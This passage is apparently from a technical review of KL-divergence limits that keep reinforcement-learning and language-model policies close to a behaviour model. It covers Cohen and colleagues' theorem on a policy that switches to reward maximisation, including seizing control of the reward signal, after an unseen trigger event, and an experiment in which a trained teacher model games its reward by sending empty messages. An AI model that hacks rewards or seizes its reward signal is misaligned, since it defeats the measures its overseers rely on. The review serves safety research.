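Optimisation then pushes the policy towards the errors. Substituting the decomposition into the Lagrangian shows that the policy is in effect penalised by λ times the true log-ratio and given a bonus of λ times the imitation error. At λ = 0.5, the bonus for the action above is 5.8 units of reward. If the action also earns a high proxy reward, both the bonus and the proxy reward push the policy towards it.

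Even if the policy π and the demonstrator π_true both have a small KL divergence from π_b, π can have a large one from π_true. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the demonstrator never takes a certain action, π_b takes it with probability 0.005, and the policy copies π_b exactly. Then KL(π‖π_b) is zero and KL(π_true‖π_b) is 0.005 nats, but KL(π‖π_true) is infinite.

### What a perfect Bayesian imitator leaves open

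Better reasoning about the same data would not remove the problem. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues analyse uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could be generating the demonstrator's actions. A program that is ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start with more weight. For each recorded action, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that action. The imitator's prediction, π_b, is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

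Suppose one program predicts an office assistant's behaviour well, and a second makes identical predictions until the first message in Icelandic arrives, then predicts whatever would maximise a certain reward. If the log contains no Icelandic messages, both programs fit it equally well, so no amount of such data changes the ratio of their weights. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the first program's weight. The imitator therefore still assigns some probability to reward-maximising behaviour after an Icelandic message, even if the real assistant would never behave that way.

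The theorem applies this construction to all programs at once. Let E be an event that happens for the first time at time t, U a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and v any number below the highest expected utility achievable from then on. Some policy then achieves more than v, and its divergence from π_b over the rest of its life is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that computes the expression in brackets, p is the probability that the Bayesian mixture assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the planning code. Since v is adjustable, we can often choose it to make v·p a simple number.

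The proof adds an instruction to each program to switch to the high-utility policy after E. The modified programs are at most Δ bits longer and make the same predictions before E, so together they hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens. π_b therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-utility policy gives it, so the log-ratio never exceeds Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. A cap on the likelihood ratio would not exclude this policy either, unless it were below 2^Δ.

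The imitator in the theorem is uncomputable, and the theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't show that training would find it. The policy is a safety problem only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work.

How worrying the bound is depends on the size of Δ. If the whole description took 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes of code, the bound would be 1,386 nats, far above any limit a designer would set for a single response. But the theorem's divergence covers the agent's whole life. A lifetime limit that allowed 10 nats per response would exceed 1,386 nats after 139 responses, and the policy could copy π_b until E occurred without adding to the divergence. With discounting, a later switch adds less to the total. If γ = 0.99, a switch after 500 steps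 would add at most 9.1 nats.

### Simple events that have never happened

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest one still to come takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events such as "it is now step T", which happens exactly once, and the fact that there are always larger numbers with short descriptions, such as 10^100. They compare the result to the experience of self-driving car developers, who keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

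Despite these problems, they keep the KL divergence. They show that limiting total variation distance instead would be worse, even if π_b copied the demonstrator perfectly. Moving 10% of the probability onto an action adds 0.1 to the total variation distance whether the demonstrator takes that action often or never. The optimal policy therefore uses the whole limit to move probability onto the actions with the highest expected utility, and they prove that no other actions gain probability. A KL limit at least rules out actions that π_b never takes.

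### A teacher who stops talking

To test whether this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without instruction training, generated the student's lines and also served as π_b for the teacher. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received the score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

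They first tried a fixed penalty per token, as language-model developers usually do. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty made no difference, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a KL limit into the network. One output set the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token, and the network mixed its own prediction with π_b's to match. The total budget per episode was 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

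With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. Most of the log-likelihood ratio accumulated in the first few messages. After that, the transcript made silence likely under the behaviour model, so further empty messages added almost nothing. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it to establish the same pattern, with moderate success.

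GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length but kept the total budget fixed, the share of empty messages stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Halving the average divergence per token therefore brought the behaviour no closer to normal. They conclude that developers should think in terms of total divergence.

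Cohen and colleagues argue that the limit failed because of the imitation, and that a perfect model of real teachers would not have allowed the same behaviour. Ten nats is a likelihood ratio of e^10, or about 22,000, and they consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is apologising for being a bother. If they are right, the trained teacher is more than 10 nats from the real data, even though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure it.

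The experiment also doesn't test a central part of the theorem. Silence is simple, but not because it maximises reward, and no unprecedented event triggered it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the first point and say that the models were too weak to test the full argument. The experiment does show that a modest one-off increase in the log-likelihood ratio can be enough to move a real language model into a simple pattern, which it then continues with almost no further increase.

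### Asking for help instead of guessing

In the decomposition, the danger comes from positive imitation error. If an imitator never overestimated the demonstrator's probabilities, the error would be zero or negative for every action, and the computed divergence would be an upper bound on the true one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator with this property in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

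The imitator keeps a set of the most probable models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models at least as probable as itself. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns it. Suppose one model gives left and right probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.3, and asks the demonstrator to choose in the remaining 10% of cases. If a third model in the set gives right a probability of zero, the imitator never goes right on its own.

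If the true model is among the candidates with initial weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The 2024 paper uses this imitator as π_b. A policy within B of it is then also within B of the demonstrator, and cannot take any action the demonstrator would never take. This replaces the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". In an unfamiliar situation the models' predictions differ, so most actions have a large log-likelihood ratio or become impossible, and the agent has to be able to stop and ask.

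Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem with 531,441 candidate models. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. The theoretical bound on the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is far looser than these results suggest, at about 10^50 for the toy problem's α of 10^−14 and equal initial weights.

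Applying this to a language model would require a set of models diverse enough that, for every action, at least one gives it no more probability than the demonstrator does. Restricting the candidates to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable in principle, but there are still far too many programs to evaluate in practice. An ensemble of networks could replace them, but networks trained on the same data in the same way may share the same overestimates, and a softmax never outputs zero. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. The designer also has to choose α without knowing the weight of the true model, which may not be among the candidates.

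A different objection is that the method restricts the system too much. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter argues that rewards generalise further than behaviour. People can recognise that a system has cured malaria even if they would not have taken any of the steps themselves. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow "decently-superhuman" performance but not the best possible.

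### Overconfident networks

The theorem requires an imitator whose predictions stay spread out in new situations. Neural networks minimise the same loss as a Bayesian predictor, and Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that networks generalise well because they too favour short programs. But nothing guarantees that a network's predictions will spread out where training data are lacking, and in robot control they can narrow instead.

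*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studies networks that output the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions. After training on expert demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door, the networks predicted a small variance near the demonstrations and a variance of almost zero elsewhere, so their predictions were most confident where they had the least data to support them.

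The cost becomes very large when π_b's variance is small. If the policy and π_b have the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by m, the KL divergence is m²/(2σ²). For m = 0.1, it is 0.5 nats at σ = 0.1 and 50 nats at σ = 0.01. To keep the cost low, the policy has to stay close to π_b's mean action, even in states where that mean is a bad guess. When Rudner and colleagues kept π_b's mean fixed and reduced its variance, the gradients exploded and the returns stagnated or collapsed.

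Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. On the door task, they gave several behaviour models the same mean and changed only the variance. The success rate was nearly 100% with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with ensembles and other neural estimates of uncertainty. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not help, because the variance needs to rise away from the data. The Gaussian process increased the time per round of training from 12 to 16 seconds with 1,000 data points, and to 47 seconds with 15,000.

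The Gaussian process's wide distribution gives almost any action a low cost, so this remedy loosens the limit where nobody has seen what the demonstrator would do, which is the wrong direction for safety. Rudner and colleagues want this because it lets the policy explore. The pessimistic imitator responds to the same uncertainty by raising the cost of actions. A collapsed variance is not a safe default either, since it commits the policy to an arbitrary action. So the theorem does not describe every network, but a network that errs in the opposite direction, with too little variance, still lacks the guarantee.

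### Estimating densities and support from a fixed dataset

Most work with learned behaviour models is in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data with no further access to the environment. Offline methods keep the policy close to the data mainly because value estimates for unrecorded actions can be far too high, and nothing in training corrects them.

Early methods modelled the recorded actions with a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood, as BRAC did in 2019, or with a variational autoencoder, a network that turns random codes into plausible actions. Other methods avoid estimating the density. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, and implicit Q-learning learns values from recorded actions alone. A third group of methods samples candidate actions from a behaviour model and executes the one with the highest estimated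 value. Like best-of-n sampling, this keeps the policy within the model's support, but it can only choose among the sampled actions. Some language-model training now also aims to keep the policy within the model's support.

A single normal distribution fits badly when the data come from several sources, such as drivers who pass an obstacle on different sides. Diffusion models can represent both routes. They turn random noise into an action over several denoising steps, each of which adds a little randomness to a mean that a network predicts. However, the log-ratio requires the action's probability, and computing that probability requires an integral over the many noise paths that lead to the action.

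Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, charge for the whole path instead. The policy and π_b start from the same noise distribution, and every step is normal with the same variance σ_n² in both models, so the divergence between paths is

E_π[ Σ_n ‖μ_π,n − μ_b,n‖² / (2σ_n²) ],

where μ_π,n and μ_b,n are the mean vectors that the two networks predict at step n. By the data-processing inequality, this is never smaller than the divergence between the final actions, so a limit on the path cost also limits the cost defined earlier. Gao and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same best policy. At the optimum, the noise path leading to a given action has the same distribution under both models, so the path adds nothing to the divergence. The proof assumes that π_b is the exact reverse of the process that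 adds noise to the data.

Training first fits π_b to the dataset, then initialises the policy as a copy of it. One set of value networks estimates long-term return minus path costs, and another estimates the value of partly denoised actions. The second set lets the algorithm improve the policy one denoising step at a time, without computing gradients through the entire path. Gao and colleagues found that an adaptive multiplier made the penalty fluctuate, so they used a fixed weight tuned for each group of tasks.

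On nine datasets of simulated running and hopping robots, the method averaged 94.7, where 100 is expert performance, compared with 92.9 for the best earlier diffusion method and 77.6 for conservative Q-learning. Replacing the diffusion policy with a normal distribution or a single fixed action lowered final performance in the two tasks where this was tested. The method also subtracts a penalty when its ten value networks disagree, so not all of the gain comes from staying close to the data. At test time it samples ten actions and executes the one with the highest estimated value, so the robot's behaviour diverges from π_b more than the training penalty measured.

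*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model as π_b but trains a simpler policy that outputs a normal distribution, which is faster to run. The method needs only the gradient of log π_b with respect to the action, which a diffusion model estimates directly. It also uses a separate safety cost. Staying close to the data would not have made a policy safe in the four tasks with speed limits, where plain imitation incurred 4 to 19 times the allowed cost. The paper's method stayed within the allowed cost every time.

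Guo and colleagues also bound how much the safety cost can rise above the demonstrator's. They assume that the diffusion model learns the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly and that the absolute log-ratio is at most ε for every state and action. The bound is loose even then, because with ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a safety cost of at most 1 per step, it allows an increase of at least 1,414, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100.

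Neither paper measures how accurate its behaviour model is on the actions that matter most for safety; the benchmarks score return and safety cost. A diffusion model learns from recorded actions with noise added, so it still extrapolates when it assigns probabilities to rare actions or in unrecorded states. A more flexible model can represent both routes around an obstacle, but its imitation error on unrecorded actions remains unknown.

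## Experiments in simulated control and games

In a simulator, researchers can measure the divergence, the training reward and the true reward together. The experiments below, which use grid mazes, simulated robots, traffic and medicine, mostly support the idea that staying near a behaviour model prevents the worst outcomes. However, the results depend heavily on which divergence the researchers limited, and several of the methods that worked best changed the log-ratio cost or dropped the fixed limit.

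### A trajectory limit in a grid maze

*Don't Forget Your Teacher* addresses the concern that a company may refuse to replace a working procedure with an unrecognisable one, even if the new one earns more. The student policy therefore maximises its return while keeping the KL divergence between its trajectories and the teacher's within a limit. Because episodes end and the divergence is undiscounted, this constraint limits the expected sum of log-ratio costs with γ = 1.

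The algorithm is a primal-dual method that estimates the divergence by averaging the summed log-ratios over a batch of the student's episodes. The step size for λ shrinks faster than the student's, so λ eventually changes slowly enough for the student to adapt to it. The student and λ converge with probability 1 to a saddle point of the Lagrangian, where the student is locally optimal, if the student is a smooth function of its parameters, takes only actions in the teacher's support, and starts training close enough to that optimum.

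A corollary drops this requirement, but it includes the claim that the return has zero slope wherever training ends inside the permitted range of parameters. This claim is false when the limit binds. In the one-state example with B = 3, the best feasible policy takes the second action 39% of the time, and taking it more often would increase the return. The error in the proof is to conclude that the divergence has zero slope because it equals the limit.

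The algorithm in the theorem was too noisy to use. In a 2×2 grid with only 256 possible action sequences, where the exact divergence could be computed, estimates from whole-trajectory log-ratios were unstable. Summing the exact KL divergence in each visited state gave a very good estimate from a single episode.

The main experiment used a larger maze in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the target gives 100. The straight route earns about 85. The teacher prefers a zigzag route that earns about 60, and it takes its preferred action in each state with a probability of about 98%. With the practical version of the algorithm, a looser limit gave the student a higher reward, but the reward kept oscillating after 5,000 iterations, a sign that the student was still choosing at random between routes.

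Random choice can be optimal under a constraint, but the paper treats it as a safety and reliability problem. Two additions discourage it. One holds the student's entropy near 0.02 nats. The other, percentile clipping, cuts any state's divergence above the ρ-th percentile down to that percentile's value, so the student can disagree completely with the teacher in some states at a bounded cost. (The printed formula takes the larger of the two values, but the description requires the smaller.)

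With ρ at 70 or 75, the student went straight to the target. At 80 or 85 it followed one of the teacher's detours and then went straight, and at 95 it followed two. At 90 it never converged to a deterministic route, probably because the best permitted return was between the returns of two deterministic routes.

### What the practical changes do to the theorem

Computing the divergence state by state does not by itself weaken the guarantee, because it leaves the expected sum unchanged for KL(π‖π_b). The other changes all weaken it.

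The experiments mostly use the reversed order, KL(π_b‖π). A second theorem covers the reversed trajectory divergence, but it needs weights that correct for sampling episodes from the student instead of the teacher. The practical algorithm leaves these weights out because they are hard to estimate, so neither theorem applies to it.

It also divides each episode's divergence by the episode's length, which makes the limit easier to choose. But this allows the 40-step zigzag route nearly three times as much total divergence as the 15-step straight route.

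Clipping removes the worst-case bound. At ρ = 80, the student can do anything in a fifth of the states it visits, and the measured divergence hardly depends on how unusual its actions are. A limit on the sum already allows divergence to be spread unevenly across states, but clipping also removes the logarithmic penalty that kept this in check.

The entropy target can rule out an exact copy of the teacher, which was certain to be feasible without it. If the teacher spreads its remaining 2% of probability evenly over three other actions, its entropy is about 0.12 nats, six times the target. The occupancy measures of low-entropy policies also do not form a convex set, so the earlier proof of strong duality no longer applies.

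The paper also tested the original order, KL(π‖π_b). With the confident teacher and no clipping, the student copied the teacher at every limit tried. A rough calculation suggests that the cost of even one disagreement was too high. Under the same assumption about the remaining 2%, always taking one of the other actions in a state has a cost of log(1/0.0067), or 5.0 nats. A limit of 0.2 nats per step, a value from the main experiment, allows only 3 nats over the 15-step route.

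A second teacher was confident in only some states and chose uniformly at random in the rest. With four actions, a deterministic choice in one of those other states adds only log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the log-likelihood ratio. As the limit rose, the student made fewer random moves, and its route became more like the zigzag. The freedom a given limit allows therefore depends on how confident the behaviour model is.

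Replacing the KL divergence with the Hellinger distance, which has a finite maximum, led to the opposite failure, in which the student ignored the teacher and took the straight route.

### A limit that grows during training

Yang and colleagues limit both the discounted sum of divergences from a baseline policy and a separate safety cost. Each update first improves the reward within a trust region, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted divergence from the baseline is within its limit, and then to the nearest policy whose predicted safety cost is within its limit. Because the safety step comes last, it can push the policy back outside the divergence limit.

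The prediction in the second step is also incomplete. As written, it uses the old policy's divergence in each state, so it accounts for changes in which states the policy visits but not for changes in how far the policy departs from the baseline within a state. In the one-state example, the predicted divergence would stay the same after every update.

Each time the safety cost rises or the reward falls, the divergence limit increases by

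v × (safety cost − safety limit)²,

where v is a constant. The aim is to make the region around the baseline large enough to overlap with the set of safe policies, even if the baseline itself is unsafe. Because of the square, the limit also increases when the policy is well *within* the safety limit. Nothing in the rule lowers it again, and a chance dip in measured reward is enough to trigger an increase.

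The researchers tested the method on five tasks, with five runs each. In two tasks, simulated robots had to collect apples or run in a circle. In two traffic tasks, the agent controlled either traffic lights that could stay red for at most 7 seconds or autonomous cars that could slow human drivers for at most 10 seconds. In the fifth task, a racing car could brake at most five times. The baseline for the car was a policy trained on a human player's driving, which performed poorly, with a reward of about 5.

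The method was the only one tested that met the safety limit in every task. On average, it earned 40% more reward than the alternatives and violated the safety limit a tenth as often. Some alternatives earned more reward in the traffic-light task, but they violated the safety limit. In the circle task, adjusting the divergence limit gave 2.3 times the reward of a fixed limit.

The comparison with penalties is less convincing. The alternatives used a penalty weight of 1 throughout, with no search for a better one. Some were supposed to reduce the weight over time by raising it to a power between 0 and 1 at each update, but the rule as printed leaves a weight of 1 unchanged.

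In the racing task, the policy's divergence from the human driver fell early in training and rose later. The policy used the human baseline to get started and then moved away from it, which makes sense when the baseline drives badly. But by the end, the limit on divergence did not hold the policy to any fixed degree of closeness to the baseline. Safety in these experiments came from the separate safety cost.

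### Limiting where the policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues compared two ways to stay close to a behaviour model. The first penalises the divergence between action probabilities, averaged over the states that the policy visits. The second penalises the divergence between occupancy measures, which also depends on which states the policy reaches. For each, they tried both the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence,

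χ²(μ_π‖μ_b) = E_π[ μ_π(s, a)/μ_b(s, a) ] − 1.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio and χ² averages the ratio itself, so rare state-action pairs cost far more under χ².

Their main theorem gives a reason for preferring the χ² divergence between occupancy measures. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under π_b, and let σ_P and σ_R be their standard deviations. If r is positive, then

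(gain in true reward)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_P − √( (1−r²) χ²(μ_π‖μ_b) ) ],

where the gains are per-step averages relative to π_b. To prove it, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π_b, and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. What remains is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, and its variance is 1−r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ_b to μ_π can raise the average of this part by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

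Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 1. A proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations, while a proxy gain below 0.6 does not guarantee any true gain. In some environments the bound is never above zero, even though a policy exists that improves both rewards. Maximising the bound exactly would still prevent reward hacking, because copying π_b gives a bound of zero.

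Occupancy measures are hard to compute, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from π_b's. At its optimum, this network outputs log(μ_π/μ_b), which the algorithm turns into a penalty on the reward.

The environments included the traffic simulator described earlier and a maze in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy reward in the maze is high when the robot stands in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political damage from restrictions, and in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, it prioritizes saving money on insulin. For each method, the table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs at the best penalty weight.

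| Method | Traffic, thousands | Pandemic | Glucose, thousands | Tomato maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 7.32 |
| χ², occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
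| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that followed from training on the proxy alone. But in the glucose task, penalising action divergence did not improve on π_b at any weight, while penalising occupancy divergence recovered most of the possible gain. In the pandemic task it made almost no difference to compare actions, and the best result of all, −10.24, came from the KL divergence between state distributions. The advantage of occupancy over actions is therefore clearer than that of χ² over KL. (For KL occupancy in the tomato maze, the paper's main table lists 6.86, but its full results include a weight that reached 7.32.)

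For this comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues picked each weight using the true reward, which a designer would not have. A small change in the weight could make the result much worse. In traffic, with the KL penalty on actions, a weight of 0.00025 gave a true reward of −1,330, while a weight of 0.0001 gave −45,720.

A heavier penalty was also not always safer. In the glucose task, the policy trained with the heaviest χ² occupancy penalty scored −113,300, well below the behaviour model π_b. That weight was at least as large as the theorem requires, so exact optimisation should not have produced a policy worse than π_b. The optimisation, the estimated divergence or both were probably inaccurate.

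### Why a small average is not enough

By the earlier bound, the total log-ratio cost limits the KL divergence between occupancy measures, so limiting the action divergence also limits the occupancy divergence. The factor 1/(1−γ) explains why penalising actions still did not work in these experiments.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the *per-step average* of the action divergence can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their counterexample has four states. In two of them, the policy has no influence, and the proxy and true rewards agree. In the third, the policy can stay or move permanently to the fourth. The true reward is 1 in the third state and −1 in the fourth, and the proxy reverses these values. If the process spends three-quarters of its time in the first two states, the overall correlation between the proxy and true rewards is still 0.5.

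The behaviour model leaves the third state with probability 1−γ at each step. A policy that leaves with twice that probability gains proxy reward and loses an equal amount of true reward.

| γ | Per-step average, nats | Total cost, nats | Change in true reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0038 | 0.038 | −0.080 |
| 0.99 | 0.00033 | 0.033 | −0.083 |
| 0.999 | 0.000032 | 0.032 | −0.083 |

As the horizon grows, the harm per step stays about the same but the average log-likelihood ratio per step goes to zero, so any fixed limit on the average admits this policy once γ is close enough to 1. A limit of 0.03 nats on the total excludes the policy in all three rows, because the total barely changes. The theorem and the occupancy bound are consistent because one concerns the average and the other the total.

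With the same numbers, a fixed penalty weight would have to be about 21 at γ = 0.9, about 250 at γ = 0.99 and about 2,600 at γ = 0.999 to outweigh the proxy gain. A weight chosen for a short task would therefore be too small for a long one. If the designer limits the total instead, training adjusts the multiplier to the task.

A limit on the total still does not guarantee an improvement. Under a limit of 0.03 nats, the policy can leave the third state slightly more often than π_b does, which lowers the true reward a little. The proxy is misleading where the policy has a choice, and the overall correlation does not show this. At γ = 0.99, the χ² penalty on state distributions would be 0.144, which exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083, so the occupancy method would reject the doubled exit rate.

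The horizon also helps explain the glucose results, where γ was 0.99. Giving a little less insulin each time changes each action only slightly, but over many doses it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. To guarantee an occupancy divergence of at most 1 nat by limiting the action divergence alone, the average action divergence would have to stay below 0.01 nats per step. A limit that tight also blocks many harmless improvements.

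The two approaches coincide for text generation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the total cost if transitions are deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Each state then contains the whole history, so the final state and action give the same information as the full sequence. The equality generally fails when an agent uses tools or talks to a person, because the replies can vary.

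They also trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on a small reward model, and measured true reward with a much larger one. The starting model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. The χ² runs were more consistent, with win rates of 52% to 54% against the starting model, whereas one of the five KL runs won only 12% of comparisons.

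### A reference that moves

A robot trained on recorded data often needs further practice in its environment, and its performance can collapse when practice begins. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by limiting the policy's divergence from a reference policy. The reference starts as a policy that matches the one learned from the recordings. Whenever a policy performs better in an evaluation during practice, it becomes the new reference.

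This reference falls between a fixed behaviour model and the previous policy in a trust region. It changes only occasionally, but over many changes it can move any distance from the original. In the one-state example with a limit of 0.1 nats per action, replacing the reference each time the policy reaches the limit raises the probability of the second action from 0.10 to 0.26, 0.47, 0.69 and then 0.88. After these four rounds, the policy is 1.66 nats per action from the original reference, more than 16 times the limit.

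Luo and colleagues intend this. In their convergence result, the multiplier converges to zero and the policy converges to the optimum of the unconstrained problem, so the limit affects only how training gets there.

On 12 datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking robots, the version based on soft actor-critic, a common training algorithm, raised the average score from 84 to 103, where 100 is expert performance. The best competing method reached 100, but its score often dropped sharply when practice began. Besides applying the limit, the method that scored 103 corrects the value estimates before practice starts. In the ablations, those corrections mainly prevented the early drop, and the limit kept later training stable.

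Choosing the reference by performance assumes that the measured reward is the true one. If the reward were a flawed proxy, the best-scoring policy might be one that had learned to exploit the flaw, and making it the reference would keep later policies close to it. Luo and colleagues also tried replacing the reference at fixed intervals, usually every 1,000 steps. This needs no evaluation, but the reference would still follow a policy that was gradually getting worse. In one hopping task, performance declined late in training, which they attribute to a loose limit and a low multiplier.

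### A floor on performance

Game designers often want an opponent that plays well and looks human, but agents trained only to win can shake and spin in ways that human players find unsettling. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) reverse the usual constrained problem by minimising a cost for unnatural behaviour while keeping the return above a minimum. They suggest a minimum of 80% of the best return achieved without the cost.

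They set a floor on performance rather than a limit on shaking because nobody knows in advance how much shaking a good player needs. In one of their games, an agent has to shake a little to collect bananas efficiently, and a limit set too low could stop it from learning. A performance floor is easier to choose because an ordinary training run shows what return is possible.

Their cost is a hand-designed measure of shaking and spinning, but the same reversal works with the log-ratio cost. In the one-state example, the policy with the lowest total cost for a return of at least 3.94 has a cost of 3 nats. The same policy maximises the return under a limit of 3 nats, so the two problems give the same trade-off. The choice of which number to fix still matters, because a designer who guarantees the return has to accept whatever divergence results. For example, a floor at 80% of the maximum return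 requires a policy that takes the second action 80% of the time, at a total cost of 13.6 nats.

Requiring a minimum return may suit a game opponent, but it is the wrong way round for a safety argument. The behaviour model's return is usually below the minimum, so the policy can't satisfy the constraint by copying it. If the return is a flawed proxy, the policy may be able to reach a high minimum only by exploiting the flaw, and the constraint then requires reward hacking.

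The practical algorithm multiplies the cost by a weight that rises smoothly from near zero to a maximum as the average return passes the floor. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight depends only on the current gap and does not accumulate past violations, so the average return can settle somewhat above or below the floor. In the experiments, the agents kept about the same performance while shaking and spinning much less. They outscored human players and shook less, but spun slightly more.

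### What these simulations cannot test

None of these studies tests the full problem, in which a policy trains on a flawed proxy under a fixed limit on the discounted sum of log-ratio costs. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* uses a fixed limit but no flawed proxy. The racing and traffic tasks of Yang and colleagues use a limit that changes. Laidlaw and colleagues use flawed proxies, but they vary a penalty weight and report rewards without each policy's final total divergence, so a designer can't determine from their results what value of B would have prevented the traffic jam.

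Small simulations also make the behaviour model look more reliable than it would be elsewhere. The researchers wrote the maze teacher's probabilities by hand, so the behaviour model there has no imitation error. In the traffic task, the simulated human drivers follow a standard formula, which is far easier for a network to imitate than real people's driving.

Five training runs can be enough to detect a frequent failure, but they provide little evidence about rare ones. Under a limit of 1 nat, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the behaviour model could, at worst, happen in nearly one episode in ten, and any of these experiments would detect that. They would probably miss a policy that raised the same risk to one in 20,000. Even 10,000 episodes without an accident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 3 in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million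 would take about three million accident-free episodes.

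## How language-model training computes and weights the log-ratio

For a language model, the log-ratio of one response is easy to compute, but the average over all possible responses is not. The policy generates a response, both models compute the log-probability of each token in it, and the training program subtracts the behaviour model's log-probabilities from the policy's. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, gives the few lines of code for this. The sum of the differences is the log-ratio for that response, and the KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over all responses the policy could generate. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue text in a given style in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their continuations were 24 tokens long and the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so the average would cover about 10^113 possible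 continuations.

Training programs therefore average over a sample of responses, and this estimate is noisy. In *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), Schulman points out that the log-ratio is negative for about half of all samples, although the divergence is never negative. In one of his examples, two normal distributions have a divergence of 0.005 nats, and the standard deviation of a single log-ratio is 20 times as large. An average over 400 samples would still have a standard error as large as the divergence.

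A small batch can thus produce a negative estimate, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. Their alternative still samples responses but computes the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* did the same in its maze. The exact calculation requires both models' full probability distributions at every position, not just the probabilities of the chosen token.

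### Three estimators

Schulman compares three estimators that need only those two probabilities. For a token sampled from the policy, let r = π_b(a|s)/π(a|s). Then

k1 = −log r,

k2 = ½ (log r)²,

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

The first, k1, is the log-ratio cost itself. k2 is never negative, and its average is close to the KL divergence when the two models are similar. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. The average of r under the policy is Σ π(a|s) × π_b(a|s)/π(a|s) = 1, so k3 has the same average as k1. Adding r − 1 also cancels much of the noise, because r − 1 is positive exactly when k1 is negative. k3 is also never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

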